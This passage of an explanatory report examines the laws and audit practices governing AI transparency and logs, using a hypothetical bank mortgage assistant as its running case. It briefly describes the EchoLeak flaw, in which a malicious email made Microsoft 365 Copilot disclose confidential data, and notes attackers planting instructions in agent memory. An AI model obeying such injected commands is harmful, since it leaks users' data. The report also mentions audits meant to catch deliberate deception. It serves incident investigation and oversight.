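Hash chains and receipts are useless if the bank never kept a log, and it may not keep one unless the law requires it to. A law can require a company to record a fact, show its records to an authority, or tell the people concerned, and any of these duties can exist without the others. For example, a bank might have to log every calculation and give the log to its regulator, but only have to tell the customer that she is talking to an AI.

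The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It covers the mortgage assistant only if the bank serves customers in the EU, so suppose the bank also offers the assistant in Ireland.

### AI Act duties in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Most duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

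| Article | Duty | Who benefits | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation for a high-risk system | Authorities and official assessors | Starts December 2027 |
| 12, 19 and 26 | Build in automatic logs and keep them | The company itself, and authorities | Starts December 2027 |
| 13 | Supply instructions and information about the system | Deployers | Starts December 2027 |
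| 26(11) | Tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them | Affected people | Starts December 2027 |
| 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content | Users and the public | Applies |
| 53 | Document general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and firms that build on the models | Applies |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system | Affected people | Not postponed, but hard to use yet |

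It is arguable whether the assistant is high-risk. The bank could call it an information service, since a member of staff decides on the actual application. But the assistant uses a person's income and debts to work out what the bank might lend her, which is close to assessing her credit. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the European Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft. The bank would be unwise to plan on an exemption.

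Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider. The bank assembled the assistant, so it is the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, while the company behind "Large" is the provider of a model. The bank therefore has to document the whole product, including parts it can't inspect.

The delay could last well beyond 2027 for products that are already in use. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The assistant launched in February 2026, so the bank could remain exempt for years if it makes no significant changes to the design.

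A significant design change is hard to define for a product with eight components. Replacing the language model with a much more capable one probably counts, and correcting a typing error in the system prompt surely doesn't. A new version behind a moving alias falls in between, and the bank might not know that the version had changed. A bank that claimed the exemption would need a dated history of its components to show that the design had stayed the same.

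### Documentation and logs for high-risk systems

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, explain how other companies' models and tools were used, and describe how the software components feed into one another. The provider must also include test results and a record of changes, and keep the documentation for ten years. The Digital Omnibus lets small and mid-sized companies supply the same elements on a simplified form.

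This is close to architectural transparency as far as design-time information goes, but it wouldn't show what the filter deleted from one customer's question.

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. For most systems, the article doesn't list which events or fields to record.

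The article does specify what logs must contain for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for credit tools could have required the figures behind each calculation. Without one, the bank could argue that its default log, which records timings but no calculator inputs, gives the "appropriate" traceability that the article requires. This argument would be weak because the log couldn't explain a wrong figure, but the article's wording doesn't rule it out.

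*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires, so the bank's period may be longer. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the model company rerouted the customer's question inside its own service, this article wouldn't require the bank to keep a record of the rerouting.

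Contracts are supposed to fill that gap. Article 25, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, and authorities will be able to fine companies that break this rule. The bank could use the rule to obtain route receipts from the model company and test results from the security firm. But the rule takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, and until then a small bank has to rely on its own bargaining power. The article exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

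*Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a finished system to be transparent enough for the deployers who buy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the bank sold its assistant to a building society, it would have to supply these instructions to the building society, whose customers would have no right to them.

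### What model companies must tell the firms that use them

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and has applied since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The model company has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and give a separate set of information to firms that build on the model. It therefore has to give the bank some details, whether or not the assistant is high-risk.

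Annex XII specifies the minimum contents of that second set, and *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data protection and AI law, reproduces them. The list includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and acceptable uses, and information about the training data. The company must also describe how the model can interact with outside software.

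The list would help the bank choose a model but would be little use in investigating the £216,000 answer. It doesn't include hidden instructions, routers, fallbacks or safeguard classifiers. The company must keep the information up to date but doesn't have to attach the version to each reply. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would be a hard case. The bank could argue that a description of the model is incomplete if it omits deliberate weakening, while Anthropic could reply that the list doesn't mention interventions on individual requests.

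### Notices and explanations for the public

Article 50 is the part of the Act that most users will notice. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Separate rules cover deepfakes and emotion recognition. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on them (COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule (FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)).

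The customer should already see a notice that the assistant is an AI. The notice doesn't have to name the model, mention a system prompt or reveal that a filter changed her question. A machine-readable mark on the reply would let software detect that an AI wrote it, but she would already know that from the notice.

The right to an explanation in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* could tell an affected person more. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The customer's husband could ask for this explanation if the bank refused their joint application, even though he had never used the app.

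Article 86 is outside the chapters that the EU postponed, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 stands. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the article that classifies systems doesn't apply to credit tools until December 2027. If someone made a request today, the bank could reasonably reply that it has no high-risk system yet. It could also rely on the exemption for older products, which applies across the whole Act, not just to the postponed chapters. A court may be more generous to the person making the request, since the EU did not postpone Article 86 when it could have.

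Lawyers also disagree about how much the right adds. An AlgoSoc commentary argues that it may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and data protection law already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues for a demanding interpretation, under which explanations should allow people to challenge a decision. For the couple, the explanation would have to include the income and debts that the bank used, since a general statement that "an AI tool helped estimate affordability" would give them nothing to dispute.

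### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A similar right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU Court of Justice settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

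An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell her, but it resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court held that it had not given her enough information, but the city authority responsible for enforcement refused to act. She went to a court in Vienna, which asked the EU court what information she was entitled to.

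The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't use either to check the decision. The court suggested that a company could say how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different.

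The bank's formula is simple, but it shows the problem well. "Income after a year of debt payments, multiplied by 4.5" is a correct statement of the rule, and the customer could read it without suspecting anything. A useful explanation would be:

- The bank used an income of £48,000 and debts of £0.
- With debts of £300 a month, the figure would have been £16,200 lower.

She would see the mistake immediately. To write those two lines, the bank needs the inputs the calculator received for her request. The model's explanation wouldn't be enough, because it may not describe the procedure applied to her.

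The customer would still have to show that the right covers her, because an estimate in a chat window may not be a "decision" with serious effects. But the court took a broad view of what counts as a decision in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If a loan officer refused the couple largely because of the assistant's figure, they would have a good argument that the right applies. British courts don't have to follow the 2025 ruling, though the UK kept the right of access when it left the EU.

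### How the court weighed trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The court rejected that approach because the outcome was fixed before anyone had examined the case. A company that claims secrecy now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see.

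This keeps the company from being the only judge of its own claim. It also protects real secrets, since the person often doesn't need them. Dun & Bradstreet's customers could learn which of their data lowered their scores without seeing the exact weights in its formula.

The arrangement works less well when the secret belongs to a supplier. The bank can give an authority its own prompt and policies, but not a description of the model company's router if it never received one. The authority would then have to request the description from the model company.

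### What authorities can demand

Authorities can see much more than customers. A data protection authority can order an organisation to provide any information it needs for its work. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can obtain the documentation and datasets for high-risk systems, and sometimes their source code. Officials have to keep trade secrets confidential. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* adds that an organisation can face sanctions for failing to keep the information needed to understand its data processing.

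The Digital Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a model company's own chatbot. It can order access to the system, demand explanations, inspect premises and require the company to retain data. A company that defies certain orders can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities would still supervise the bank's assistant, because the bank rents its model from an outside company.

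These powers suit the disputes over ChatGPT's routing and Fable 5's hidden safeguard, where one company controlled both the model and the product. But an order to retain records can't recover a log that the company never made or has already deleted. Until the logging duty starts, much of the available evidence depends on what companies have chosen to save.

### European and international standards

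Technical standards could settle many of the details that Article 12 leaves open. Two relevant ones were still drafts at the end of 2025. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies, ISO and IEC, are responsible for ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. In 2025, ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. It gives companies a shared vocabulary but doesn't set a format for logs.

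The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of European standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. These standards matter legally because a company that follows a "harmonised" one, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO standard doesn't have that effect in the EU unless the EU adopts it in this way.

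The best outcome for the bank would be a standard that required companies to log every value passed to a tool. If the final text only repeats that logs should be "appropriate", companies could comply and still be unable to find the missing £300.

### US federal purchasing and Canadian banking rules

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and its label for hospital software lapses on 28 December. But the federal government sets conditions for the AI it buys. In July 2025 an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025, giving agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

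The memorandum sets out the basic information vendors should provide, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Agencies that need more can ask for details such as system prompts, content filters and test results, but they should generally avoid demanding the model's weights. These questions stem from concern about political bias, but the answers could also help an agency find out why its chatbot omitted a fact.

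US officials can therefore ask by name about two components that Annex XII leaves out. But they ask as customers, so the answers go to the agency, which has no general duty to make them public. The answers also describe only how the vendor set up the product, so a vendor could disclose every filter without recording which one blocked a particular reply.

Canada's approach focuses on financial institutions. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The rules are in Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal banking and insurance regulator, and take effect on 1 May 2027. They cover how institutions manage "model risk", the danger that a model is wrong or misused.

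E-23 defines a model broadly enough to include traditional statistics as well as AI. Institutions have to keep an inventory of their models, including those from outside suppliers, and manage each one from design to retirement, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. If the mortgage bank were Canadian, its language model would need an entry, and the input filter and router might too if they use machine learning. A sensible reviewer would treat the system prompt as part of the assistant's configuration, although it isn't a model.

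The guideline should help OSFI find out which version the bank had approved and who was responsible for it. It doesn't require a trace of each answer, and it gives customers no right to see the inventory.

### Whether the rules reach five facts about one answer

An investigator trying to explain a disputed answer would want to know the model version, the system prompt, the route, the retrieved sources and anything a safeguard did. The table compares how the rules treat these facts. "Perhaps" means a rule's general wording could cover the fact, but a company could plausibly argue that it doesn't. "If saved" means an authority can demand the fact but can obtain it only if the company has a record of it.

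| Rule | Type of duty | Model version | System prompt | Route | Retrieved sources | Safeguard action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs, from December 2027 | Record | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps; yes for remote biometric identification | Perhaps |
| AI Act technical documentation, from December 2027 | Record and show authorities | Yes, for the product | Perhaps | Possible routes only | Perhaps, in general terms | Design only |
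| AI Act Article 50 | Tell users | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act Article 53 | Tell firms that use the model | Describes the model, not the version that answered | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Tell affected people | No | No | Only the AI's role in the decision | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | Tell affected people | No | Only its effect on the result | No | The personal data and principles applied | Only its effect on the result |
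| Investigation powers under the GDPR and AI Act | Show authorities | If saved | If saved | If saved | If saved | If saved |
| US purchasing guidance | Tell the buying agency | Perhaps, through a model card | Yes, if the agency asks | No | No | Filters in general, not one action |
| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | Record and show the regulator | Yes, for the approved model | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

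## What auditors and investigators need

An authority that can demand records still has to know which ones to ask for, and that depends on the job. Some auditors check a product before anything has gone wrong, while others investigate a single failure, such as the £216,000 answer.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) noted that outside audits of leading AI systems mostly relied on black-box access, in which auditors send questions and study the answers. White-box access lets an auditor examine and change the model itself, while grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, including source code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

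To explain a product's answers, it helps to separate logs and configuration from other internal information:

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the product | Whether the assistant ignores car loans today | Which component is at fault, and what happened in March |
| Logs and configuration | What happened to one customer's question, and at which step | Why the model responded as it did, and who accepted the risk |
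| Models and code | Whether a component fails when tested alone, and what a model can do with its safeguards removed | Whether customers received that version |
| Internal documents and staff | Who knew about a problem and what they decided | Whether the running product matches their account |

Suppose an auditor asks the mortgage assistant the same question twice, once with a £300 monthly car loan and once without, and gets £216,000 both times. This shows that the assistant ignores the loan, but she can't tell whether the filter, the model or the calculator is responsible because she can't test them separately. Casper and colleagues make the same point about input and output filters in general.

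They also argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible questions, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. For example, a chatbot may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query it can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If she has white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to users' politics.

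*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access. Queries test the real system, whatever is inside it, and carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor who read only the bank's documents, for example, would find a filter and a calculator that each work as described. She would need queries to discover the fault and other access to explain it. White-box access is most useful for finding dangers hidden in the model, so it would add little in the £216,000 case.

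### Assurance levels for frontier AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They want auditors to examine each company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company might offer its safest product for inspection while using a riskier one internally. Brundage and colleagues also describe configuration drift, in which a company changes a prompt, filter, router or search source after the audit, perhaps only for some users or at certain times of day.

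Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some filters on or off; selected documents | Obvious gaps between stated policies and documentation; basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
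| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models; sample logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; continuous monitoring; any decision or process | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
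| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; several audit teams; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projects that AAL-2 will be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. It says the higher levels might be possible in 2027 and describes the costs as very uncertain. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if auditing grows.

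Two recommendations from Brundage and colleagues would suit much smaller products. The first is that, at AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the model she tested is the one customers use. The second is that each certificate names the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, and lapses or goes under review when any of these changes materially. An engineer switched the mortgage assistant's filter from standard to strict on 16 February, two weeks before the wrong answer. If the assistant had held such a certificate, it would have come up for review that day. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold.

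### Records for investigating an incident

A bank wouldn't commission a $300,000 audit because one figure was £16,200 too high. Someone investigating that figure needs less access to the company than an auditor does, but much more detail about one event.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, and sorts the causes of incidents into three types. *System factors* are choices in training or design, including the system prompt and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information in a particular use. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person. The £216,000 answer involved all three types: a filter that deleted the loan, a calculator that treated a blank as zero,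 and a model that didn't flag the blank.

To test such explanations, investigators need three groups of records:

- **Activity logs** contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including prompts, web pages, filter results and reasoning text.
- **System documentation and access** includes the exact versions and settings, a history of changes and, for serious incidents, a way to run the same system again.
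- **Tool information** includes each tool's version and permissions, what the agent asked it to do, what it returned, and its state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues match each record to the causes it can help identify. A change log can help identify system factors, and a user's prompt can help identify contextual ones. A model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, although Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning may not be faithful.

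They also say that a company's incident report should name the model version and tools and link to public documentation. The company should keep the full prompts and outputs, which may contain personal data, in case an investigator asks for them.

The EchoLeak flaw shows how little investigators can learn from public information. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a real request or recognised that it wasn't one and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. They would also have needed documentation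 of the defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend this kind of list to attacks on agents. They want companies to record:

- everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, since an attacker may have planted an instruction there
- who started each action, and whose permissions the agent used
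- how much independence the agent was designed to have, and how much it had in practice

EU law will require companies to keep logs for six months, but a slow attack may come to light only later. Detailed reports also create a risk, because an attacker could cause an incident to force a company to reveal its secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. They call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory.

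### Investigating a complaint about the mortgage assistant

Suppose the customer relied on the £216,000 figure and made an offer on a house. In May a loan officer applied the bank's rule correctly and approved only £199,800, so the purchase fell through. On 8 June the customer complained to an outside investigator that the bank had given her unsuitable advice.

The investigator should first tell the bank and its suppliers to stop deleting records. If the bank keeps full logs for six months, it will still have the entry for 3 March. If the model company deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025 according to Ezell and colleagues, its copy disappeared in early April.

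The investigator can then work through these questions in order:

| Question | Record that answers it | Who holds it | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the customer see? | The reply as displayed, with any warning | Bank; perhaps the customer | The investigator can't judge whether the reply was advice or a rough estimate |
| 2. What did she type? | The whole conversation, before filtering | Bank; perhaps the customer | She can't tell whether the customer left out the loan or the assistant lost it |
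| 3. What was the right answer? | The lending policy in force on 3 March | Bank | She can show only that the figure conflicts with today's policy |
| 4. Where did the figure go wrong? | The inputs and outputs of each step | Bank | Repeated tests may point to a likely cause but can't confirm it |
| 5. Why did that component do this? | The filter's version, setting and documentation | Bank and security firm | She can't tell a defective filter from a badly chosen setting |
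| 6. Which model answered, and did its supplier intervene? | Version, fallback and safeguard records | Model company | She can't rule out a contribution from the supplier |
| 7. Who accepted the risk? | Approvals, waivers and test results | Bank | She can find the product faulty but can't say who was careless |
| 8. Did the error cause the loss? | The offer, emails and the loan officer's decision | Customer and bank | She can uphold the complaint about the figure, but not the claim for the lost house |
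| 9. Who else was affected? | Other traces with a deleted amount and a blank debt field | Bank | The bank should contact everyone who got a figure while the filter was on strict |

Asking the questions in this order can save a lot of work. Here, the answer to question 4 shows that the loan disappeared before the question reached the model, so the investigator has little reason to pursue question 6 or demand the model company's secrets. If the model had received the loan but left it out of its request to the calculator, question 6 would be one of the most important.

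Advice can also be unsuitable even when the calculation is correct. Suppose the customer had typed that she was about to start a year of unpaid leave, and the assistant had replied with a correctly calculated £199,800. Every step would look normal in a log of the figures, so the investigator would need the whole conversation to notice that the advice might be unsuitable.

The cause of a gap determines what she can conclude from it. If the bank deleted an entry on schedule before the complaint, she can infer little about the bank's conduct. If it deleted the entry afterwards, she has good reason to be suspicious. If it never recorded the step, the system's design has a weakness. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against the company. They borrow this rule from financial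 auditing and add arbitration for disputes. The rule is fair for records the bank controls, but auditors who apply it could penalise the bank for a supplier's refusal.

### Why no company has all the evidence

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Cobbe, Veale and Singh's 2023 work on algorithmic supply chains for the point that, as AI systems become more modular, responsibility for them falls on many organisations instead of one. The evidence is also spread across these organisations.

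Commercial secrecy is only one reason auditors may lack information about a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. The mortgage fault was of this last kind, so before the complaint, an order to hand over every document about the fault would have produced nothing.

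Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, that the organisation legally required to explain a decision in the EU often doesn't have the evidence to do so. Businesses that connect their software to an AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or later processing. Such a log would show the bank that the model's input contained no loan, but not that the customer had mentioned one.

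*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility among companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By these criteria, the bank would bear most of the responsibility here, since it chose the strict setting and postponed the test of the whole assistant. This approach is reasonable, but it takes more evidence than blaming a single company because an investigator has to establish what each company knew.

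### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a car crash shows what can happen when the company under investigation also controls the evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on. While he looked for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

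*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected moments after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician gave him data on a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot.

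In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes he found the data in a forensic copy, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

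Both sides then used the data. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at a steady 62 mph. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The data showed what the system had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

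In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, with support from business groups including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (about $128 million).

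A year before the crash, Fortune (2018) had already reported that US accident investigators could read Tesla's data only with the company's cooperation, whereas an aircraft's flight recorder stores data in an accessible format. The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a physical copy of the data for five years. A user of a cloud-based chatbot has no such copy. If the bank and its suppliers lost their records of the £216,000 answer, a forensic expert couldn't recover them from the customer's phone, except perhaps for the text she saw.

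### Ways to give investigators access

Contract terms are most useful before anything goes wrong. The bank could require its suppliers to report the model version with each answer, announce changes, save records when the bank notifies them to, and answer an investigator's questions. But a small bank may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms, and the customer usually couldn't enforce them because she isn't a party to the contract.

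A duty to preserve evidence would have helped in the Tesla case, where the car deleted copies and an employee probably did too. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it when an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions. However, some providers offer approved business customers "zero data retention", under which they normally store no inputs or outputs. This protects privacy but leaves no records to preserve. A duty to preserve records also doesn't entitle anyone to see them.

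Companies can let investigators inspect evidence under controlled conditions when it is too sensitive to hand over. Casper and colleagues describe remote systems that run an auditor's tests on a model without letting her copy it. She could first develop the tests on a mock version. An auditor could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use to examine each other's secrets before a merger, and they also want the room to protect the auditor by preventing the company from watching her tests and preparing for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

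Secure rooms make sense for inspecting model weights or source code, but they would be excessive for the mortgage complaint, which depends on a few log lines and a filter setting.

Unlike the other arrangements, a regulator can compel an unwilling company to cooperate, potentially including a supplier that has no contract with the customer. But its powers may end at a border, and it doesn't have the staff to investigate every disputed figure, so most complaints will depend on what the bank can obtain from its suppliers. The bank should therefore insist first on a contract term that requires suppliers to save records on request. This is a small burden for a supplier, and inspections and regulators' orders are of little use once the evidence is gone.

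### Whether audits become a paper exercise

Critics of auditing argue that companies learn to produce what auditors check instead of improving what they sell. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the auditing scholar Michael Power, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". The mortgage bank could give every system prompt a version number, a named approver and a fingerprint, and pass an audit of its records while still giving customers with car loans the wrong figure.

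The history of financial auditing supports this worry. Brundage and colleagues note that the US created a board to oversee auditors only after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They accept that AI audits could also become box-ticking, especially since standards take years to update while AI changes within months. But if the rules are too loose, companies can look for a lenient auditor.

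One proposal is to fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose and change their methods. An independent body would inspect the auditors, possibly by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal also includes payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. These safeguards are sensible, but most don't yet exist for AI, so there is no evidence of how well they would work.

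Much of the documentation that investigators need is missing. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as slow and optional, and that poor logging hinders audits. An investigator can't test whether a filter setting caused an error if nobody recorded the setting.

The more practical defence is for every audit to test the product itself as well as review the paperwork. An auditor could take 100 random conversations in which customers mentioned a debt, recalculate each figure from what the customer typed, and compare it with the figure on the screen. If the filter had caused errors in 5% of such conversations, she would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one, even if the bank had filed all its approvals properly.

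## What ordinary users can understand and use

A line such as "Income £48,000, debts £0" under the £216,000 figure would have alerted the customer without any audit, but more detail than that might not have helped her. In several experiments, people who saw more of how an automated system worked became more confident without making better decisions.

### Judging a disclosure by its effects

A disclosure is useful to customers if it changes what they understand or do, so a company can test it like any other feature. For the mortgage assistant, the bank could measure:

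- comprehension: whether customers can say which income and debts the figure depends on
- error detection: whether they notice a missing loan
- appropriate reliance: whether they accept right figures and reject wrong ones
- ability to contest: whether they can tell the bank what is wrong and get it corrected

It would be easier to ask customers how much they trust the assistant, but trust can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose the assistant gives 100 customers an estimate, and 60 of the estimates are right. The bank then tries adding a fluent explanation to each one. (The figures are invented.)

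| | Estimate alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right estimates accepted, out of 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong estimates accepted, out of 40 | 16 | 30 |
| All estimates accepted | 64 | 84 |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 72 | 64 |

With the explanation, 6 more customers accept a right estimate and 14 more accept a wrong one, so there are 8 fewer good decisions. The bank might still think the explanation is a success, because acceptance rises from 64 to 84. The harm could be greater than the drop in good decisions suggests, because accepting a wrong estimate can be worse than doubting a right one. A customer who doubts a correct figure can phone the bank, but one who believes the incorrect figure of £216,000 may lose a house.

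### Early experiments on too much detail

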